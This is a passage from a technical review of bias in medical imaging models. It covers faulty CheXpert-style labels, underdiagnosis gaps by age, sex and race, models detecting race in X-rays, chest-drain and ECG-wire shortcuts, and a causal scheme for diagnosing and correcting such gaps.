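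Irvin and colleagues tested the CheXpert software on 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labelled by hand. The average F1 score over all 14 labels was 0.95, but the score for "no finding" was only 0.77 (Bernhardt and colleagues quote it as 0.76). This label is harder because overlooking a single phrase can make the software label a sick patient as healthy. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the F1 score for this label was 0.54 on reports from MIMIC-CXR.

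Most of the mistakes are "no finding" labels on reports that describe disease. In a check of 1,000 Brazilian reports for *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*, the software recognised 99% of the reports that described no disease, but only 70% of the reports it labelled "no finding" were correctly labelled. Zhang and colleagues had a radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports with this label, and only 64% described a patient without findings.

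Label errors affect the underdiagnosis rate because researchers calculate it only from patients whose labels show disease. This excludes sick patients wrongly labeled "no finding". If the model also calls them healthy, researchers count its answer as correct.

All three checks compared the label with the report, so they don't measure what the doctor missed. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares labels for 650 X-rays that people made from the images with labels that others made from the reports. The two image readers marked a pleural effusion in 114 and 122 cases, and in 136 after resolving their disagreements. The two report readers marked one in only 92 and 93.

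### Label accuracy by group

Few studies have checked whether labels are worse for some groups. Zhang and colleagues chose their 1,200 reports so that each combination of sex and ethnicity had about 200. They found no significant difference in label accuracy by sex, ethnicity or the combination of the two. Accuracy did differ by age, and was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40. They suggest that poor labels may partly explain why their models had a lower AUROC in the oldest patients.

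However, this check measured how often a "no finding" label is right, a positive predictive value that depends on how many patients are healthy. Suppose the software wrongly gives this label to 10% of reports that describe disease, whatever the patient's age, and correctly gives it to every report that describes none. If 600 of 1,000 young patients are healthy, it labels 640 as "no finding" and is right for 94% of them. If 150 of 1,000 old patients are healthy, it labels 235 and is right for 64%. The software could therefore read both groups' reports equally well and still produce the age difference that Zhang and colleagues found.

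*Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (2024) tested four labelling tools against three radiologists who read the same reports. One set of reports came from 692 MIMIC-CXR patients in Boston, balanced by age, sex and race, and the other from 3,665 patients in Indiana. Error rates differed significantly between age groups for every tool on the Indiana reports and for all but one on the Boston reports. Three of the tools, including CheXpert's, made the most errors in patients over 80, at 15.8% on average. GPT-4, now an older language model, made the most errors in patients aged 60 to 80, at 8.3%. Older patients tend to have more illnesses, so the tools have more chances to make errors.

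These age differences can't easily explain the results of the 2021 underdiagnosis study. In Boston and at Stanford, the models classified sick patients as healthy most often among the young, whose labels seem to be the most reliable.

Mistakes by the doctors are harder to measure. Mottez and colleagues measured how often eight radiologists disagreed with the majority when labelling the same CheXpert images. The rate was between 8.7% and 10.0% for men and women, younger and older patients, and White and Asian patients, and the team concluded that label errors are probably not a major cause of the gaps. That conclusion is too strong, because the comparison by race covers 276 White and 51 Asian patients and no Black patients, and radiologists who agree may all have missed the same thing. Radiologists also can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray, as the paper notes, so the eight would not repeat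 a mistake that came from knowing who the patient was.

To check the labels without relying on anyone's reading of the image, Zhang and colleagues linked 42,877 X-rays to hospital records and asked whether patients with the same "no finding" score were equally likely to survive their stay. If doctors had overlooked disease in Black patients and the model had learned to do the same, Black patients should have died more often than White patients with the same score. The team found no such difference, though mortality was higher for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other". This is only mild evidence against the idea that doctors overlooked serious disease in Black patients, because survival depends on much more than an X-ray shows, and Black patients in MIMIC-CXR are younger on average, which could hide a difference.

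### When the test labels contain the same mistake

Bernhardt and colleagues argued that faulty labels can make a biased model look fair and a correct one look biased. In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 400 are ill. Doctors diagnosed all 400 in group A. In group B they missed the 100 patients with the faintest signs, so 300 patients are labelled ill and 700 healthy. One model recognises the disease perfectly, and another has learned to copy the doctors' diagnoses.

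| | Correct model, A | Correct model, B | Copying model, A | Copying model, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients called ill | 400 | 400 | 400 | 300 |
| **Measured against the labels** | | | | |
| Ill patients called healthy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Healthy patients called ill | 0% | 14% (100 of 700) | 0% | 0% |
| **Measured against the truth** | | | | |
| Ill patients called healthy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% (100 of 400) |
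| Healthy patients called ill | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When scored against the labels, the model that copies them makes no errors in either group, even though it misses a quarter of the disease cases in group B. The correct model appears to raise 100 false alarms in group B, but all 100 are patients whose disease the doctors missed.

In the 2021 study, groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis. Neither model shows this pattern, but a different kind of mistake can produce it. Suppose doctors miss a random quarter of the ill patients in group B, however clear the signs are. A model can't learn which patients they will miss, so it learns a lower risk for everyone in group B. An X-ray with a true risk of 60% then scores 60% in group A and 45% in group B, and a threshold of 50% flags it only in group A. Here the measured underdiagnosis rate is accurate, because the patients with a disease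 label are a random sample of the ill patients in group B.

The 2021 results therefore fit random oversights better than consistent ones. They would fit just as well if the model had correctly learned that the disease is rarer in some groups, because a disease that often goes unrecorded in a group also appears rare in the training labels.

Bernhardt and colleagues also point out a contradiction in blaming the gaps on underdiagnosis in the training data. A measured gap shows that a model is biased only if the test labels are largely correct in every group. But the test images were drawn at random from the same dataset as the training images, so the training labels would then be largely correct too, and the model could not have learned underdiagnosis from them. This objection applies less to random oversights, which don't change the measured underdiagnosis rate, but nobody knows whether the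 oversights in the reports are random.

Every error rate measured against the software's labels in MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert or NIH ChestX-ray14 has this weakness, so the real gap between two groups may be larger or smaller than the measured one, or reversed. Results checked against an independent standard, such as those for biopsied skin lesions, breathing tests in Ontario and breast cancers confirmed during follow-up, are more reliable.

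Resampling doesn't correct wrong labels. In the example, a researcher might draw 400 patients labelled ill and 600 labelled healthy from group B, to match the recorded prevalence in group A. About 86 of those 600 would actually be ill, and the correct model would still seem to have a false positive rate of 14%. A separate threshold for group B doesn't help either if the developers choose it with the same labels. Researchers therefore need to label the images again, as Bernhardt and colleagues recommend. If the disease is visible in the image, a new reading is enough. Otherwise, they need another test or the patient's later history.

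Labels made by a model cause a related problem. *False Confidence* (2026) examines segmentation of the neck spine on MRI scans, using a dataset in which experts outlined some scans and a model trained on those outlines did the rest. Any new model trained on the experts' outlines produces outlines closer to the old model's than to the experts'. Scoring it against the machine-made outlines raised its Dice score, a measure of overlap, by about 8 points. The scores also varied less within each group, which can change whether the model is judged fair, so the paper recommends reporting the size of any gap between groups as well as its statistical significance.

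*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) found that the quality of machine-made outlines was significantly related to the patient's age, but age explained only about 1% of the variation in quality.

### Mislabelling one group on purpose

When the errors in a dataset's labels are unknown, researchers can add known errors and study those instead. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) used five collections of chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal photographs. They divided the patients into two groups by sex, age, race or skin type, wherever the data allowed, which gave 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. In one group of each pair, they relabelled a random 25% of the positive training images as negative. They trained ten networks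 on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all of them on original labels.

They also trained networks to predict the patient's group from the image. The AUROC for this, their measure of subgroup separability, ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. In the five combinations where it was below 0.9, the altered labels caused no significant loss of accuracy in either group. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost accuracy, and the loss grew with separability. The other group was unharmed except in MIMIC-CXR, where men also lost accuracy, perhaps because the network learned separate rules for men and women and so had fewer images to learn each from.

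The formula for learned base rates also explains this result. A model's score is an average of the risks that the labels imply in each group, weighted by how likely the patient is to belong to each group given the image. If the image identifies the group, the model can learn the faulty rule for the mislabelled group alone. If the image doesn't identify the group, the weights are the groups' shares of such images, and the model applies the same mix of the correct and faulty rules to every group.

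The table applies this to an X-ray with a true risk of 60%, when a quarter of the disease in group B is mislabelled.

| Group B's share of the images | Group recognisable: score in A | Group recognisable: score in B | Group not recognisable: score in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 45% | 57% |
| 50% | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |
| 80% | 60% | 45% | 48% |

With a threshold of 50%, the model misses these patients in group B whenever it can recognise the group. If it can't, a small mislabelled group does little harm, because the other patients' correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. A large mislabelled group causes missed disease in both groups. In that case, Jones and colleagues expect performance to fall equally in both, so comparing the groups would not reveal the problem.

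The networks trained on altered labels also retained more information about the patient's group when the images contained more of it. Networks trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship between the two. Faulty labels seem to make the patient's group more useful for predicting the label.

The theory is convincing, but the experiment supports it less firmly than the results suggest. All six combinations above 0.9 are chest X-rays and all five below are skin or retinal photographs, which differ in other ways. The chest datasets are much larger. Disease is also far more common in them, so relabelling a quarter of the positive images changed 16% to 24% of the affected group's labels, compared with 3% to 8% in the others. Jones and colleagues measured harm as lost accuracy over all images, so if a network trained on the HAM10000 skin images had missed a further quarter of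 the positive cases in women, its accuracy for women would have fallen by only 3 percentage points. A fairer test would keep the images and the disease the same and change only how recognisable the group is.

### Group size and the labels that set the threshold

Stanley and colleagues added label errors to one patient group in a dataset of 192,090 mammograms from Emory University. Radiologists grade breast density from A (mostly fat) to D (mostly dense tissue), and the team trained a network to separate the low grades, A and B, from the high ones, C and D. They relabelled 30% of that group's grade C patients as low-density. They left grade D unchanged because grade C is next to the low grades and so is easier to mistake for one.

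In some experiments, the team grouped images by the maker of the mammography machine, which a network could identify perfectly (AUROC 1.00). In others, they assigned images at random to three equal groups, which a network could not tell apart (AUROC 0.50). They set the threshold to give a 10% false positive rate on a separate validation set, whose labels were either correct or had the same kind of mistakes as the training data. They always measured the final error rates against the correct labels.

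The table gives the results for the mislabelled group only. Each of the last three columns shows sensitivity, then the false positive rate.

| Mislabelled group | Share of images | No mislabelling | Threshold from correct labels | Threshold from faulty labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 33% | 92% / 11% | 91% / 11% | 83% / 4% |
| Fujifilm | 3% | 92% / 7% | 75% / 1% | 73% / 1% |
| GE | 8% | 91% / 17% | 78% / 9% | 73% / 7% |
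| Hologic | 89% | 92% / 10% | 90% / 10% | 52% / 1% |

When the mislabelled group was small and recognisable, sensitivity for that group fell by 13 to 17 percentage points, even though the threshold was set using correct labels. Sensitivity stayed nearly the same for the other makers' images, which had correct labels. When the mislabelled group was a random third of the images, the labelling mistakes made almost no difference as long as the validation labels were correct. With faulty validation labels, sensitivity fell to about 83% in all three random groups, including the two whose labels were correct. These results support the theory better than the earlier experiment does.

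By the bell-curve formulas, the error rates for the Fujifilm images imply that the average scores of low-density and high-density images were 2.9 standard deviations apart both before and after the mislabelling, so the network still ranked these images as well as before. Their scores had dropped by about 0.7 standard deviations. Faulty labels can therefore lower both sensitivity and the false positive rate without changing AUROC, as a learned base rate does.

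The largest drop in sensitivity, to 52% for Hologic, came from the threshold. Relabelling 30% of Hologic's grade C images as low-density adds about 23,000 dense images to the 96,000 in the dataset that really are low-density. If only 10% of these 119,000 images, or about 12,000, may score above the threshold, nearly half of the 23,000 mislabelled images must fall below it. A similar share of the correctly labelled grade C images must also fall below it, because they look the same. With correct validation labels, the same network had a sensitivity of 90%.

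When the faulty labels affect the majority, a hospital could avoid most of the harm by checking its threshold on a few hundred carefully labelled images. The check hardly helps when the faulty labels affect a small, recognisable group and the hospital uses one threshold for everyone, because the majority determines that threshold.

Stanley and colleagues assumed that the original density grades were correct and tested only one rate of mislabelling. They also defined their recognisable groups by make of machine, so the experiment does not show how large the effect would be for race or sex.

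### Searching for faulty labels without correct ones

Parikh and colleagues propose a way to look for annotation shift in segmentation when no correct labels are available. They divide the images into several parts and run each part through a network trained on the others. They count a pixel as suspect when the network's prediction is confident but differs from the pixel's label. A higher share of suspect pixels in one group suggests that its labels are worse, and the direction of the differences suggests whether annotators drew the outlines too large or too small.

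The method works only if the network has not learned the labelling mistake. If a group is easy to recognise and its labels are consistently wrong, the network may learn to reproduce the wrong labels. Parikh and colleagues warn that differences between the network's predictions and the labels may also be the network's own errors. They treat their results on a public set of skin lesion images as exploratory because each lesion had only one outline. Without a second outline, they could not attribute the differences between lighter and darker skin to labelling mistakes.

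## Models that recognise race, sex or age from the image

A model can apply a group's base rate, or copy labelling mistakes that affect only that group, if the image reveals who belongs to it. As expected, X-rays reveal sex and approximate age, but radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from an image.

### Race in X-rays, CT scans and mammograms

Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict self-reported race from several kinds of image. The chest X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and Emory University, and the team measured how well each network separated each racial group (Asian, Black or White) from everyone else. For the other images, the networks only had to separate Black from White patients.

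| Image | AUROC, same collection | AUROC, other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.91 | – |
| Hand X-ray | 0.87 | – |
| Mammogram | 0.81 | – |

The team then looked for simpler characteristics that might reveal race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of at most 0.55, and the disease labels predicted it with at most 0.61. Breast density reached 0.54, or 0.61 together with age. A combination of age, sex, disease and body size reached 0.65. The networks recognised race about equally well in men and women, in every age group, and in patients with no finding. Dimming the brightest parts of the X-ray to hide differences in bone density hardly affected the result, although the team could not check whether some bone was still visible.

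The AUROC was 0.75 after training on a set of MIMIC-CXR images with an equal distribution of diseases, which fits less well with the other results. The main text doesn't discuss this figure. Disease may matter more than the other tests suggest, or the matched training set may have been much smaller.

Information about race is spread across the image. In *Reading Race*, an early version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) cut each X-ray into nine squares. Networks given only one square from the top row separated White patients from others with an AUROC of 0.87 or 0.88, compared with about 0.91 when only one square was missing. Squares from the bottom row were less informative, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.75. Networks also recognised race in images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

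Gichoya and colleagues found no single feature that explains these results. They doubted that the way staff take the images could be responsible, because the hospitals in Boston and Stanford presumably X-ray everyone in the same way. That is not entirely true in MIMIC-CXR, where bedside films are more common among White patients than Black patients (76% against 69%). But this difference can explain only a small part of the results, because guessing race from whether a film was taken at the bedside would give an AUROC of just 0.535. Sutariya and Petersen cite later work by Burns and colleagues, who could identify race from the number of pixels at each brightness level, without any information about the shapes in the image.

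### Containing, encoding and using

Three claims about race are easy to confuse. An image contains information about race if some network can learn to predict race from it. A disease model encodes race if someone can predict race from its features, the numbers it computes before the final layer. The model uses race if its disease scores depend on that information. A model can only encode information that the image contains, and can only use information that it encodes. But it doesn't necessarily encode all the information in the image, or use all the information it encodes.

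Gichoya and colleagues showed convincingly that medical images contain information models can use to recognise a patient's race. They also wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes", but they based this on earlier reports of racial disparities and did not measure any themselves. The claim still needs separate evidence, though the worry is reasonable because a radiologist who can't see race in an X-ray would have trouble noticing that a model relies on it.

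### Retraining the last layer

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a disease model also learns features that predict race. They trained a DenseNet-121 to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR, froze every layer except the last, and replaced that one with a new layer trained to predict race. The new layer could only reweight features that the network already computed for disease. It reached an AUROC of 0.80 for Asian, 0.86 for Black and 0.84 for White patients. The team concluded that disease models are likely to learn cues related to race and use them in their decisions.

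Glocker and colleagues objected that this test can't show whether a network uses race or only encodes it. Suppose a network computes two features and adds them to get its disease score. One patient has the values 3 and 1, and another has 1 and 3, so both score 4. If race correlates with the difference between the two features, a new last layer can subtract one from the other, get 2 and −2, and tell the patients' races apart. The features encode race, but the disease score is the same for both patients.

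To show that this matters in practice, the team applied the test to four networks. One was trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and another was untrained, with random settings. The table gives the AUROC for predicting race on CheXpert.

| Network under the new last layer | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
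| Disease model, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| No training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The photograph network had not been trained on X-rays, so it can't have learned to detect race in them, yet its features predict race as accurately as the disease model's do. More recent networks give a similar result. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports an AUROC for race on CheXpert of 0.76 for DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and 0.78 for RAD-DINO, which was trained on chest X-rays.

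Training on disease therefore seems to add little information about race to what general-purpose features already hold. Disease models may still use race, because their last layer can give weight to whatever information is there. Lotfinia and colleagues found the usual racial gap in false positive rates with an untrained encoder, but that model may also have used race, since the encoder still passes some of the information in the image to the classifier on top.

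### Multitask training and the feature space

Glocker and colleagues proposed two further checks. One uses the multitask network described earlier, which predicts race and sex as well as disease. If race helped to detect disease, learning to predict race might have improved the disease predictions, but their AUROCs stayed the same. The multitask network also predicted race better than a new last layer on the ordinary disease model could, by about 0.17 in AUROC. This is evidence against another explanation for the unchanged AUROCs, that the disease model already had all the racial information it needed.

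The team also checked how the features vary between patients. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the features vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. They applied it to 3,000 patients from the CheXpert test set, 1,000 from each racial group, with similar ages and rates of disease in each group. In the disease model, the main direction separated sick from healthy patients. They saw no pattern by race or sex, but younger patients clustered with those labelled "no finding". In the multitask network, the main direction separated men from women, the second separated sick from healthy patients, and race appeared mostly in the third and fourth.

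Directions at right angles are like the sum and the difference in the two-feature example, so a network can encode race strongly without mixing it into the disease score. Statistical tests mostly supported what the plots showed. Along the direction that separates disease, only one of eight comparisons between racial groups or sexes was significant. But the disease model's final scores for pleural effusion differed significantly between Black patients and each of the other groups. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the models use race, but warned that their plots could miss weak effects.

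The check is also incomplete, because the team published these plots only for CheXpert, where multitask training barely changed the error rates. On MIMIC-CXR, the same training widened the racial gap in effusion errors, as one would expect if that network used race.

### Removing an attribute from the features

A more direct way to test whether a model uses a patient characteristic is to delete that information and see whether the predictions get worse. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (June 2026) does this for 24 patient characteristics and ten findings, with 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR. For each of six frozen foundation models, the researchers used linear regression to estimate the part of every feature that a characteristic predicts. They subtracted that part, trained a new classifier on what remained, and measured how far AUROC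 fell.

| Characteristic | AUROC for predicting it from the features | Fall in AUROC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The models encoded sex and race more strongly than heart failure, but removing information about heart failure reduced performance far more. Removing information about age lowered the AUROC by 0.012. The best predictor of the drop in performance was how strongly a characteristic was associated with the finding in the patients' records, which explained about half of the variation. Heart failure causes fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart, so a classifier loses useful evidence without it, whereas sex has little connection with most of these findings.

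The study is good evidence that strong encoding doesn't imply strong use, but it doesn't show that the use of race is harmless. In the effusion example with prevalences of 27% and 16%, a model that made full use of the base rates had a sensitivity of 73% for Black patients instead of 83%. If a fifth of the patients are Black, using those base rates raises the AUROC over all patients only from 0.900 to 0.902, according to the bell-curve formulas. The measured fall of 0.0015 for race is similar. The comparison is rough because that fall is an average over ten findings, but a fall this small can accompany a large difference in missed disease at a shared threshold.

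The researchers also tested whether removing race would narrow the gap in AUROC between the best and worst racial groups. The gap went from 0.071 to 0.070, then widened to 0.079 when they also removed heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). But this test can't detect the kind of shift that a learned base rate causes, because lowering every score in one group doesn't change that group's AUROC. There may also have been little real difference to remove. The average AUROCs of the four racial groups were between 0.752 and 0.767, and the paper attributes part of the gap to chance variation in the smaller groups.

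The method removes only what a linear formula can predict. Afterwards, a small neural network could still recover sex from the features with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. A model trained end to end could in principle use that information. The researchers repeated the test for five characteristics with a method that also removes some nonlinear information, and sex and race again mattered least.

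### Varying how strongly a model encodes age or race

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, varied how much information about age a disease model encoded and measured how its errors changed. They added a second output that predicts age and controlled how that output's errors altered the shared features during training. A positive setting made the features more informative about age, while a negative setting made them less so. They trained 125 models for each task, five at each of 25 settings.

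They then measured how much each model's errors depended on age. They fitted one curve for the probability of a positive call at each age among patients with the disease, and another among patients without it. They call the average steepness of the two curves separation. It is zero if error rates do not change with age, and a separation of 0.01 means that the odds of a positive call change by about 10.5% per decade of age.

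If a model uses age in a way that makes its errors uneven, separation (the measure of that unevenness) should rise as the model encodes age more strongly. To test the method, the team also trained models on altered versions of the NIH data, in which they increased or removed the age difference between patients with and without an effusion. In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding went with more uneven errors.

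| Task | Characteristic | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data (sick patients 3 years older) | Age | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased data (11 years older) | Age | 0.67 | under 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced data (similar ages) | Age | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart, CheXpert | Race | 0.47 | under 0.001 |
| Acne, skin photographs | Age | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The clearest evidence comes from the two altered datasets, one biased and one balanced. Among models that encoded age about equally well, predicting it to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, average separation (a measure of how uneven errors are across ages) was 0.038 after training on the biased data and 0.002 after training on the balanced data. How uneven a model's errors are thus depends mainly on whether age predicts the disease in the training data, and little on how well the model encodes age.

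The result for enlarged hearts is the best evidence here that a chest X-ray model uses race. Some of the models that encoded race less were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so the racial information was not needed for accuracy. For effusion, weakening the encoding of age also lowered the overall AUROC. Some of the improvement in fairness may therefore come from poorer detection, since a model that guesses at random performs equally badly at every age. Brown and colleagues limited this problem by excluding models with an AUROC below 0.8.

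The researchers concluded that the acne model's uneven errors did not come from a shortcut, even though its patients with acne were almost 19 years younger than the others and the model was much less sensitive in older patients. But the correlation is nearly as large as the one for effusion in the original data, where they did find a shortcut, and the two results fall on either side of the usual 0.05 significance threshold, so it is safer to call the acne test inconclusive. The method can also detect only whether a shortcut has an effect, not how much of the gap it causes.

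Brown and colleagues call a model's use of a characteristic a shortcut if it makes errors differ more between patient groups without improving performance much. By that definition, using age is not in itself a shortcut, because some diseases are more common in older people and a model that ignored age could be less accurate.

### What a correlation across models can show

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering four labels, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods. They retrained each model's last layer to measure how strongly the model encoded a patient's group, then compared that measure with the gap in missed disease between two groups, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

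Models that encoded age, race or sex more strongly had larger gaps in error rates between patient groups. The correlation between encoding strength and gap size was 0.82 for "no finding" and age, 0.81 for an enlarged heart and age, 0.71 for effusion and race, and 0.59 for pneumothorax and sex. The researchers took this as confirmation that models use demographic shortcuts.

Those correlations are weaker evidence than the experiments of Brown and colleagues, because the models also differed in other ways, such as how fast they learned. In an invented example, two models score only the visible signs of a disease, which are clearer in older patients. In the better-trained model, the average score of sick patients is 2.0 standard deviations above that of healthy patients among the old, and 1.1 among the young. At a false positive rate of 20%, its sensitivity is 88% for old patients and 60% for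 young ones, a gap of 28 points. The other model's scores are 1.5 times as noisy, so its sensitivity is 69% for old patients and 46% for young ones, a gap of 23 points. Age is also easier to infer from the better-trained model's scores, because they separate clear signs from faint ones more sharply. The model that encodes age more strongly therefore has the larger gap, although neither model uses age to score patients.

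Yang and colleagues excluded models with an AUROC below 0.7, but both invented models would pass that limit, with AUROCs of about 0.85 and 0.76. A correlation across models can therefore show that encoding is a useful warning sign, but to establish that it causes the gap, researchers have to change the encoding and keep other differences small.

The team also trained models with methods meant to correct the gaps. Ordinary models missed an enlarged heart about 20 percentage points more often in one of the two age groups. A method that removes information about the patient's group from the model's features closed this gap at a similar AUROC. A method that focuses training on the group with the worst results, without trying to remove that information, did the same, so a gap can close even if the model's features still contain information about age.

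The corrections often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the Boston models on five other datasets and compared the gaps there with those in Boston, for 16 combinations of label and patient grouping. For effusion and age, the models with small gaps in Boston also had small gaps elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.98. In five combinations the correlation was negative, meaning that models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere.

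In one of their examples, a model trained on CheXpert to predict "no finding" had almost the same underdiagnosis rate in women and men at Stanford. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. The similar rates at Stanford did not show that the model would get much worse for women than for men at a new hospital.

When the team could use only Boston data to choose a model, picking the one that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps between patient groups elsewhere than picking the one with the smallest gap in Boston. This fits the idea that models rely on correlations that hold at one hospital but not at another. The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ greatly overstates the certainty, because the comparison covers only 42 combinations of dataset, label and patient grouping.

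Sutariya and Petersen found a less encouraging result for race. They trained disease models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on CheXpert. Blacking out everything outside the lungs and their immediate surroundings reduced the AUROC for race from 0.62 to 0.57, but the average racial gap in AUROC for disease stayed at about 0.08. Cropping the image to a box around the lungs reduced the AUROC for race less, to 0.59, and the gap fell slightly, to 0.07. Blacking out harmed disease detection more than cropping did. As in the June 2026 study, gaps in AUROC would not show a shift in scores.

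### Chest drains and ECG wires

A model can have different error rates in men and women without using sex. Olesen and colleagues traced the sex gap in pneumothorax detection to chest drains, a shortcut that is more common in men's X-rays. They sorted the test images into clusters with similar features, separately for patients with and without the disease, and compared the clusters where the model's scores were furthest from the labels with those where they were closest. The share of images with a drain differed between these clusters, so they tested whether drains caused the sex gap.

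The size of such an effect depends on how much the shortcut's frequency differs between the groups. If a model found 90% of pneumothorax cases with a drain and 50% of those without, the NIH drain rates given earlier (49.5% for men and 42.8% for women) would give it a sensitivity of 70% for men and 67% for women. Even this heavy reliance on drains would produce a gap of only about 3 points. The sex gap was no longer significant in the test where drains were equally common, but that test used CheXpert images, so drains may explain less of the gap in the NIH data.

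For atelectasis, the same method pointed to heart monitor (ECG) wires. Olesen and colleagues checked 100 images from each of four clusters by eye. Among patients with atelectasis, wires appeared in 99% of images in the best cluster and 50% in the worst. Among patients without it, they appeared in 10% in the best cluster and 95% in the worst. The model evidently uses wires as a sign of atelectasis. The link to the sex gap is less certain than for drains, because Olesen and colleagues do not report how often wires appeared in men and women, or any test with wires equally common in both.

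## Telling the causes apart and choosing a correction

Lower sensitivity in one patient group can come from a learned base rate, milder illness, bedside X-rays, faulty labels or a shortcut such as a chest drain. These causes can produce the same error rates but need different corrections. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) proposed a scheme for sorting them. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the scheme in 2024, and *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* restated it in 2025.

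### Disease features and group features

The scheme divides the content of an image into two parts. Disease features are the signs that the disease itself causes, such as fluid around a lung. Group features are whatever reveals the patient's group, such as skin colour or the traces of a particular scanner. A dataset is unbiased, in this scheme, if the group features add nothing to the disease features as a guide to the label:

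P(label | disease features, group features) = P(label | disease features)

The group features would not help a perfect model trained on such data make predictions. The equation can fail if a disease looks different in different groups (presentation), is more common in one group (prevalence) or is labelled differently across groups (annotation). Presentation includes differences in severity and in the scanner.

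Each of these can be a real difference that a model should use or a fault that developers should correct. Jones and colleagues suggest imagining a hospital free of bias and asking whether the difference would still exist there. The table gives their examples.

| | A model should use it | Developers should correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density | Regions refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease |
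| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Some racial groups have less access to a skin clinic, which distorts the recorded rates |
| Annotation | Doctors take age into account when they diagnose osteoporosis | Software labels reports less accurately in some languages |

### Why the records alone cannot settle the cause

Suppose groups A and B each have 400 patients with suspicious chest X-rays, and doctors diagnosed the disease in 240 patients in group A and 180 in group B. The diagnoses may all be correct, and a harmless condition that looks the same on an X-ray may be more common in group B. Or doctors may have missed a quarter of the cases in group B.

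| | Group A | Group B, if the diagnoses are right | Group B, if doctors overlooked disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious X-rays | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| – with a diagnosis | 240 | 180 | 180 |
| – with the disease | 240 | 180 | 240 |
| Risk that a model learns | 60% | 45% | 45% |
| True risk | 60% | 45% | 60% |

A model that recognises the group learns a risk of 45% for group B in both cases, because the images and labels are the same. Biopsies or the patients' later history might show whether that figure is right, but more records from the same hospital would not.

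Jones and colleagues argue that opposing causal explanations can fit any training dataset equally well. Choosing a fairness measure therefore means assuming something about the cause. Requiring equal sensitivity against the recorded diagnoses means assuming that those diagnoses are a fair standard, while requiring the model to call an equal share of each group positive means assuming that the recorded difference in prevalence should not exist.

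Real data are usually less clear-cut than this scheme. Each of its diagrams shows one difference between patient groups, but a hospital's groups may differ in severity, prevalence and label quality at once. Jones and colleagues knew of no method for images that could preserve the fair differences in a dataset while correcting the unfair ones.

### An order of checks

Developers can still rule out some explanations, and it makes sense to start with the checks that need no new data.

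| Check | If the gap remains | If the gap disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Resample patients to find how large a gap chance produces | The groups really differ on this kind of test set | The test shows no gap, but may be too small to detect one |
| Compare AUROCs and whole ROC curves instead of error rates | The model ranks one group's patients less well | The scores are shifted, so the threshold matters |
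| Compare patients within the same hospital, view and age band | Something else contributes | The mix of hospitals, views or ages probably explains the gap |
| Measure the errors again with new, independent labels | The model really makes more errors in one group | Faulty test labels created the gap |

One of the models tested by Lotfinia and colleagues shows why a developer shouldn't stop after the second check. The model, which detects pneumothorax using features from RAD-DINO, raised a false alarm on 34% of Asian patients' X-rays and 11% of Hispanic patients' X-rays. Chance would produce a gap of about 3 percentage points between racial groups, so it doesn't explain this one. The groups' AUROCs differed by only 0.04, which was not significant. Because the Asian and Hispanic patients came mostly from different hospitals, the model may need a separate threshold for each hospital rather than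 for each of these groups.

The comparison between insurance groups is an example of the third check. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients within the same hospital, the false positive rate differed significantly between insurance groups in 116 of 117 models. When they also compared only patients in the same age band, the difference remained significant in 18 models. The median gap fell from 8.9 to 6.3 points, while the gap expected by chance rose from 2.0 to 5.4. Age therefore explains part of the difference, but the groups were also smaller, which made a real difference harder to detect.

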